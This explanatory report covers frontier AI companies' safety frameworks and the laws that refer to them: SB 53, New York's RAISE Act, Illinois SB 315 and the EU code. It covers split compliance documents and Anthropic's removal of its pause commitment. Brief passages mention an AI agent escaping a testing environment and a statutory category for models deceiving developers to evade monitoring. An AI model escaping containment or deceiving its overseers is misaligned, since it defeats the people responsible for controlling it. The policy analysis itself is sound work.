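# How AI companies have changed their policies in ways said to limit regulation, and the arguments for and against

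## Company safety frameworks and the laws that refer to them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, most of them have published a safety framework, a set of rules that a company writes for itself about how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the first law to require the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and the European Union has a voluntary code that covers many of the same subjects.

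The companies have meanwhile kept rewriting their frameworks. Critics argue that some of these changes, and some of the companies' interpretations of their own rules, leave regulators with less to enforce. The companies instead cite competition from rivals, experience with earlier versions, legal clarity and changes in the technology. To judge between these explanations, readers need to know roughly what a framework contains and, more precisely, which parts the laws apply to.

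### What a safety framework contains

The core of most frameworks is an if-then rule. For example, a company might write that if tests show a model can substantially help a person with ordinary scientific training make a dangerous pathogen, it will not release the model until it has filters that block such help and security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model. The level of ability that triggers the rule is called a capability threshold, and the required protections are called safeguards.

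A company has to make several choices before such a rule means anything. It has to choose which kinds of harm to cover, which tests to use, since nobody can observe "substantial help" directly, and who decides whether the results cross the threshold. It has to describe the safeguard closely enough that an outsider could tell whether it exists. It also has to decide what happens if the model crosses the threshold before the safeguard is ready. One option is a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing models until the safeguard is ready. The company can revise any of these choices later, and a small edit to a test or a definition may matter as much as deleting the rule.

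Safety frameworks also contain administrative material alongside the if-then rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives a fair idea of this material. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the draft from the perspective of a hypothetical developer. It has sections on monitoring a model after release, independent outside assessors, the report that accompanies each model, and who inside the company is responsible for which risk. METR based the draft mainly on the EU code and partly on existing company policies and SB 53, which suggests how much the voluntary and legal documents now overlap.

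### From voluntary promises to law

Anthropic published the first of these documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The order is no longer in force, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares nine state, international and company proposals, notes that most US state bills still use its threshold as their reference point.

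At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies moved from individual policies to a shared promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which now have 20 signatories. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. No authority can penalise a company for ignoring these commitments. CSIS counts them among the lightest-touch of the nine instruments it compared. It also cites a tracker by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which graded the signatories on how well they had kept the commitments. Anthropic received a B– and the other leading companies received a C or worse.

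California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have placed duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and he commissioned a report on what to do instead. The report appeared in June 2025 and emphasized transparency. SB 53 followed three months later. While drafting it, legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. New York's legislators dropped a similar duty from their bill after fierce opposition. CSIS concludes that the stricter state bills failed and that those that mirrored existing industry practice became law, a process in which the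 companies' lobbying played a part.

SB 53 turned an existing kind of corporate document into a legal requirement. In the findings at the start of the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, the legislature observed that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or sufficiently.

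### How SB 53 works

The statute applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

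"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

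A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies once it has assessed a model against them, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of internal deployment (the company's own use of unreleased models). The law specifies these topics but does not set any capability threshold or prescribe any safeguard. The thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer", and a company that rarely uses outside assessors can comply by accurately saying so.

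The statute requires the company to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the company makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval, and the statute sets no standard that the justification must meet. On its face, the 30-day window also allows the company to operate under the new text for some weeks before the public sees it.

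Before or when releasing a new model, every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Companies can put all this in the system card, the safety report they already publish with a model. For internal deployment, a large developer instead sends a summary of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

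SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers four kinds of incident. The first two are loss of control over a model and theft of model weights, which count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is the only one that can apply before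 any injury or damage has occurred. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Separate provisions protect employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public.

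Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, by suing a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Attorney General can sue over failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with the company's own framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them. The maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest companies. The law has no rule for counting violations, so the total penalty for a long-running breach is unclear.

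### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The other two state laws use "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The thresholds for training compute and revenue are identical, and whole paragraphs match SB 53 almost word for word.

New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, differs from California's mainly in creating an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, that can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. It also requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework, while California requires only a description of the company's approach. The Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

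Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify Illinois's SB 315 as the first of these laws to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. Under the law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the company, sees unredacted documents, and reports on whether the company has substantially complied. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit requirement and the requirement to have a framework both do not start until 2028.

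Following the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is one way for a company to show that it meets its binding duties under the EU AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted, commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" framework. The EU rules have a wider reach than the American ones. The AI Act's heavier duties begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the EU's AI Office can also designate smaller models. The risks covered include large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The code also calls for outside evaluation, though CSIS points out that a company can avoid it if the model is similar to one already considered safe or if the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

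| Instrument | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
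| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | None under the code itself | Published July 2025; voluntary |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois penalties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them was due to begin a year later.

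New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state began to register developers on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In California, two further laws from September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, establish a state-recognised system of AI auditing. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists them among the session's most discussed measures. Congress could still preempt much of this, meaning that federal law would override state law. A bipartisan discussion draft would suspend state rules on model development for three years, but Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports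 that nobody has formally introduced it.

### A duty whose content the company writes

SB 53 requires each company to follow a safety framework that the company writes itself, rather than a common standard. A company may change its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. New York and Illinois take the same approach.

Suppose a company's framework contains the rule about pathogens described earlier, which forbids releasing a model that crosses the threshold without filters. If the company releases such a model without them, it has failed to comply with its own framework, and California's Attorney General can sue. But if the company had first amended the rule to promise only to "consider" filters along with other measures, the same release would probably not be a breach, even though the risk to the public would be the same.

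After the amendment, the company must still cover the ten topics, report incidents and avoid misleading the public. SB 53 does not excuse breaches that took place before the amendment. The change is also visible, so journalists, legislators and rival companies can compare the two texts and criticize the reasons given. But the duties that most directly affect the decision to release a model depend on wording that the company controls.

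Legislators had reasons to let companies design their own safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong practices, while waiting may leave the public unprotected. SB 53 leaves the design to the companies, which hold much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues regard the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later ones. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

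A law that penalises broken promises gives companies an incentive to promise little and to keep their promises vague, because doing so lowers their risk of a penalty. How serious this problem is will depend partly on implementation. Singer and colleagues list how detailed frameworks must be among the choices California still has to make, and New York's office could use its rulemaking power to ask for more detail. The Illinois audit is of limited help here because it checks whether the company complied, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass.

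### Lower exposure and the wish to lower it

Regulatory exposure is the range of a company's conduct that a regulator or court can examine, restrict or penalise. The amendment in the pathogen example reduces this exposure, because the Attorney General could have penalised the release before the change but probably could not afterwards. Readers can usually establish this by comparing the old and new wording with the statute, without knowing what anyone at the company was thinking.

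The claim that the company made the change to lower its legal exposure is separate and harder to prove. Its exposure would fall just as far if it had replaced a firm rule with a looser judgment because its scientists found that the test behind the threshold gave unreliable results. A company might also rewrite a passage on its lawyers' advice to limit its exposure and gain nothing, because a court reads the new words the same way as the old. A lawyer who rewrites an ambiguous sentence may also have mixed motives, wanting both to clarify it and to limit liability, and might not be able to say which mattered more.

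Evidence of motive therefore has to come from outside the text. Internal documents or testimony would be the best evidence. Without them, one can check whether the stated reason fits the change, or whether the company made the same change where no law applied. Critics' accusations show only what the critics believe. The timing of a change helps a little, but less than it seems to. No company could incur a penalty under SB 53 before 1 January 2026, so an amendment made in 2025 did not reduce any existing liability under it. But the bill had been before the legislature since January 2025, so a company that expected it to pass had time to prepare.

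## Separate documents for legal compliance and for voluntary commitments

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but the company decides which document that is. It can designate an existing safety framework, which makes every promise in it enforceable. It can also write a new document to meet the legal duty, known as a compliance framework, and keep the older one as a voluntary policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written new documents.

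### How one framework became two

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that this document would be its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

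Anthropic also praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew. For Anthropic, that protection covers only the commitments in its compliance framework. Its promise to pause development if safeguards were not ready was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so SB 53's rules on amendments probably did not apply when the company removed the promise in February 2026. This made little difference to the amendment, because Anthropic published the new text and its reasons, which is all the statute would have required. The promise's absence from the compliance framework would have mattered more if Anthropic had broken the promise in January, while it was still in force.

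OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the new document applies relevant parts of that approach to specific legal obligations. For California, the *Frontier Governance Framework* states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". For the EU Code of Practice, it is only the public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework, which implies that a fuller version exists.

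### What each document requires

The legal and voluntary documents differ most in what must happen after a model crosses a threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that when Anthropic created its Frontier Compliance Framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy still specified protections for each capability level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher calls the Frontier Compliance Framework "significantly thinner" and writes that it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

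| Document | Risks covered | Thresholds | When a model crosses one | Who may change the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (voluntary) | Chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage, automated AI research | Capability levels for each risk | Keep current protections, disclose capabilities and monitoring, or pursue published goals, depending on the risk | Anthropic |
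| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework (legal) | Cyberattacks, all four types of weapon in SB 53, sabotage, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Tiers of capability | No binding safeguards, according to Gallagher | Anthropic, which must publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | "High" and "Critical" | Sufficient safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | OpenAI |
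| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (legal) | Cyberattacks, all four types of weapon in SB 53, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Three tiers, except for manipulation | No release if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level | OpenAI, through a process that its lawyers oversee, with the same 30-day rule |

The entries for the Preparedness Framework describe the version of April 2025.

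In both pairs, the legal document covers more risks than the voluntary one. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which have no category in its current Responsible Scaling Policy. By July 2026, the framework also listed harmful manipulation (Anthropic, 2026). This probably reflects European rules, since METR's example framework, which draws mainly on the EU code, always includes manipulation among the risks to assess. OpenAI's legal document covers manipulation too, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no tiers for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand.

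OpenAI reused its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks in its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, without weakening them. The document's second and third tiers closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels, in places word for word. For example, a model reaches the second tier for weapons if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process of making such a threat without human intervention.

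The Frontier Governance Framework also commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, and it describes deciding whether a model has reached a threshold as a holistic judgment based on all the evidence. The framework does not specify which safeguards a second-tier model needs. The Attorney General could probably win a case if OpenAI had recorded that a risk was unacceptable and released the model anyway, or had skipped a required step, such as running evaluations before deployment or documenting why it accepted the risk. Proving that OpenAI had accepted too much risk would be much harder.

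Several people at OpenAI can propose changes to its legal document, including the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the general counsel and the chief compliance officer. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are required. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but that wording does not explicitly give either body the right to veto them.

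Some of the stronger checks at Anthropic are in its voluntary document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund report that an outside party checks each year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, a review that SB 53 does not require. Anthropic also promises to publish risk reports every three to six months, which cover some models that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund consider the content of these reports broadly similar to that of the confidential risk summaries that SB 53 requires companies to send to the state.

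### OpenAI's legal framework from January to May 2026

SB 53 required OpenAI to have a published framework from 1 January 2026, almost five months before it published the Frontier Governance Framework. The best evidence of which document OpenAI used to comply in the meantime is a February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required.

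OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework's wording, which OpenAI conceded was ambiguous, and said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nolan does not report OpenAI arguing that the Preparedness Framework was a voluntary document outside the statute, which would have been a simpler defence if some other document had been its legal framework. OpenAI therefore very probably treated the Preparedness Framework as its SB 53 framework during those months, although Nolan quotes no one saying so directly.

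If so, OpenAI's regulatory exposure fell in May. The February dispute was about a fairly specific rule, under which a High rating for cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and the two sides disagreed about whether the rule had a further condition. The Frontier Governance Framework contains no such rule and promises only "appropriate" safeguards. In a similar dispute today, the Attorney General could not point to a specific safeguard in the legal text, though the Preparedness Framework would still govern a case about the February release.

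OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details on how it governs deployment. The Attorney General could argue that these references make at least the appendix part of the legal framework. That would be difficult to argue, because OpenAI has plainly named the other document as its legal framework.

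The timing does not show that OpenAI was responding to the February dispute. EU enforcement was due to begin in August, and OpenAI wrote the new document for the European code as well as for California.

### One document or two at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

xAI has kept a single framework and renamed it. The Risk Management Framework that xAI (2025) published in August 2025 and the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework that xAI (2025) published at the end of December have almost the same opening and scope. The later version adds a sentence stating that it complies with SB 53. As a result, xAI entered 2026 with numerical release criteria in its legal framework. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

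In June 2026 xAI (2026) replaced this text. Neither number appears in the new sections on risk assessment, risk acceptance and safeguards, where xAI instead says it will proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Two sentences about this decision are identical to sentences in the framework OpenAI published a month earlier. One of them refers to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", although xAI's sections on risk define no tiers. The companies may have used a common template. xAI removed specific promises from its legal framework without creating a second document.

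Google also appears to use one document. It presents its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, as a set of protocols for severe risks, without the kind of legal label that Anthropic and OpenAI use. The overview refers to SB 53 only through a footnote link to Anthropic's announcement. But the April 2026 update added more detail on risk management and a description of internal governance, both of which the new laws address. If this is Google's SB 53 framework, the company is legally required to follow its rule that a model at a critical capability level needs a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before general release.

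There is less evidence about Meta. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it as one of nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* lists it as one of five companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Neither source shows whether Meta has a separate compliance framework.

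### If a company breaks a voluntary promise

Suppose a company's voluntary policy promises that an independent laboratory will test every new model for biological risk before release. Its compliance framework, like OpenAI's, says only that the company "may" seek advice from outside experts. A rival then announces a better model, and the company releases its own without waiting for the laboratory.

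The Attorney General would first consider SB 53's penalty for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). The company has complied with the document it designated, so on a straightforward reading it owes nothing. But the statute defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a voluntary policy could also fit that definition. At the start of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's explanation of the February update, says that Anthropic meets the legal requirements through public documents "including" the compliance framework. A court might still conclude that the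 legislature meant only the framework that the company had published to comply with the law.

Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that the ban on misleading statements extends beyond what a company says about its own framework. The ban could therefore cover a statement about risk management in a voluntary policy.

But a promise does not become a false statement just because the company later breaks it. The Attorney General would have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or that it continued to advertise the laboratory test after deciding to skip it. The case would be easiest if the company falsely reported in a system card that it had completed the test. If the company sincerely made the promise and later changed its mind, the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably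 protect the original promise. Legislators added this exemption through amendments that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. The company would be safest if it announced before the release that it was dropping the test.

Consumer-protection law applies regardless of which document a company calls its framework. State laws and the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibit deceptive business practices, and since the 1990s the Commission has brought cases against companies for breaking promises in their privacy policies. Attorneys general have begun to apply similar laws to AI safety. In August 2026 a group of them wrote to OpenAI after one of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published, they say that OpenAI failed to confirm that the environment was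 secure and isolated. The group asserts that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The allegation concerns a security failure rather than a broken promise in a safety policy.

In the laboratory example, the hard part would be showing that the promise was likely to affect consumers' decisions, as a deception case generally requires. Most chatbot subscribers have probably never read the developer's safety policy, and most people a pathogen would endanger are not customers. The case would be stronger if a hospital or government agency had relied on the policy when it chose the product.

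Employees would also have less protection. If skipping the laboratory test did not violate the law, SB 53 would protect an employee who reported the omission only when it created a specific and substantial danger to the public. Anthropic has an anonymous internal channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but has described the channel as part of its voluntary commitments.

### Whether the binding text is thin by design

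Gallagher argues that Anthropic has created a "dual-track system", in which its detailed commitments are unenforceable and its legal document is vague and discretionary. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with. She fears that other companies will copy the approach if the one with the strongest reputation for safety responds to a binding law by minimising its commitments.

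This criticism makes a claim about the text and a claim about motive. The claim about the text is largely right if, as Gallagher reports, no binding safeguards accompany the tiers. The legal document covers a broader range of risks, but a regulator has little to enforce if Anthropic does not have to do anything specific when a model reaches a higher tier. On motive, Anthropic has said that it wrote the document to satisfy SB 53 and other rules. Lawyers preparing such a document would normally leave out promises that the law does not require, so a wish to limit liability may well have influenced its content. This does not show that Anthropic split its policy to avoid regulation.

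The companies' main reply is that legal requirements differ from what a company aims to do. OpenAI says that its legal document meets "baseline" requirements, while the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. There are also practical reasons to separate the two. SB 53 measures harm by deaths and property damage and applies only above a certain amount of training compute, while a company may want its engineers to use other definitions or to examine smaller models. METR, which has no models of its own to protect from liability, draws a similar distinction, saying that its example framework does not represent what it would recommend "absent regulatory requirements".

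METR's example also shows that a compliance framework can be specific. For each tier of risk, it describes the safeguards a developer needs to proceed. For instance, before developing a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks autonomously, the hypothetical company must have security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing the model, it must verify the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced cyber capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI could have included similar rules. They might want two documents to separate minimum commitments from ambitions, but that does not explain why the legal one should lack specific safeguards.

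A stronger defence is that penalties for broken promises discourage companies from making them. Suppose a company thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of protecting its model weights against government hackers within a year. In a voluntary policy, it can announce this goal and accept some embarrassment if it fails. If it made a firm commitment in its SB 53 framework, it would face a 30 per cent chance of a violation, so its lawyers would probably advise it to promise something easier. The public would then not learn about the more ambitious goal, and the company's staff could not use it to press for more resources.

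SB 53 makes this problem worse in one respect, because its good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not a company's honest failure to follow its framework. Burdensome commitments can also distort the tests that trigger them. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. The pressure he describes came from the drawbacks of slowing down rather than from legal penalties, though the threat of a lawsuit would presumably add to it.

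The size of the penalties partly determines how much they discourage companies from making promises. Gallagher compares the maximum fine of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion and argues that the fine deters very little. If so, it should also do little to discourage promises. But a violation could also lead to a lawsuit that exposes internal documents and damages the company's reputation.

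The evidence for this argument so far is mixed. xAI dropped its numerical criteria six months after they became part of a legal framework, which fits the argument, though it was also rewriting the document to follow the European code. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment even though that commitment was in a voluntary document, and cited competition as the reason. Voluntary policies were also not especially demanding to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic received the highest score, 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

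A company could also avoid much of the problem within a single document by labelling some statements as commitments and others as goals. Anthropic already does this in its voluntary policy, where it lists safety goals and says they are not hard commitments. If a compliance framework used the same labels, a missed goal would probably not count as a violation, and the firm commitments would remain enforceable.

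### Who should write the minimum standards

SB 53 sets no minimum for companies' safeguards, so companies can write thin frameworks. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thinks this is arguably a strength of the law. Gallagher reports that Ball, too, points to the speed of technical change and concludes that technologists should take the lead. According to Singer and colleagues, Ball worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and is now at OpenAI.

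xAI's two legal frameworks show how quickly a standard can become outdated. In December 2025, xAI wrote that outside tests placed its models below a human professional at offensive hacking, and that it was relying on its basic policy of training models to refuse harmful requests. Six months later, it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help in finding weaknesses and developing ways to exploit them. A law that had prescribed safeguards for cyberattacks on the basis of the first assessment would have been out of date within months. Companies can revise their own documents faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

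Gallagher agrees that policymakers should probably not write the technical standards, but she does not think the companies should either. Her model is financial accounting. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an independent nonprofit with technical expertise, writes the accounting rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board. Auditors then check each company's accounts against those rules.

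She also cites a proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their plan, the government would set the required outcome, for example that a model should not enable an amateur to make a dangerous pathogen. Private organisations licensed by the government would compete to develop technical methods for achieving it. They could update their tests without waiting for new legislation, which would address much of Ball's concern about speed.

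Both models are difficult to apply because AI risk is harder to measure than a company's revenue. OpenAI acknowledged during the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute that it had no definitive way to assess whether a model could operate independently over long periods. An outside body would face the same gap in the science, and would probably need to recruit many of its experts from the companies it was meant to check. If private regulators compete, developers may also choose a lenient one, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw licences.

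An independent standard would also hold every company to the same minimum, so a company's basic legal duties would no longer depend on how much it chose to promise. The company could then publish a more ambitious voluntary policy without making those duties stricter, and the case for keeping ambitious promises out of the law would be much easier to accept. Anthropic (2026) has since proposed part of such a system. Under its June 2026 plan, the largest developers would test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, and answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results.

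## Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause

Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The commitment was part of a voluntary policy, so the company could withdraw it without changing its legal framework. Anthropic explained the decision in detail and gave the lack of government action as one reason. Nine months later, it held back new models until their safeguards improved, and described this as voluntary.

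### The promise and its exception

The older RSP sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, combined filters and security measures for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Once a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards in place. In its summary of the 2024 version, Anthropic called this a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

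Under the heading "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", Anthropic said what it would do if the safeguards were late. It could use interim measures if they gave the same level of assurance. Otherwise it would take the model out of use, or delete the weights if they were not secure enough. It would also pause training of any comparable or stronger model until its security met the standard.

The promise had an exception. If another developer had crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. It would then acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not invoke this exception in February 2026. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one company paused while less careful ones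 carried on, had "not yet arisen".

Anthropic had loosened parts of the RSP before. In October 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, it doubled the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six. It also downgraded a threshold to a "checkpoint" for models that can copy themselves and operate independently, so that reaching it prompts more testing but does not automatically require safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. None of these edits changed the rule that safeguards had to come first.

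### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 has two lists of safeguards. The first contains the steps Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do. The second contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" these on its own.

The difference is clearest in security against theft. RAND, a research organisation, ranks the protection of model weights on a scale from SL1 to SL5. SL4 should withstand most ordinary operations by the world's most capable state hackers, and SL5 even their top-priority ones. The previous RSP required protection against state-level thieves at its highest threshold for AI research. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that the industry have "security roughly in line with RAND SL4". For the same kind of model, Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, complete logs of its AI development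 and better internal testing of its safeguards. A company could do all of this without achieving the result described in the industry list, which is that even a team backed by a leading state could not do much more harm by using or stealing the model.

The change was much smaller for dangers that Anthropic's models might already pose. The company still promises, without reference to competitors, to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons.

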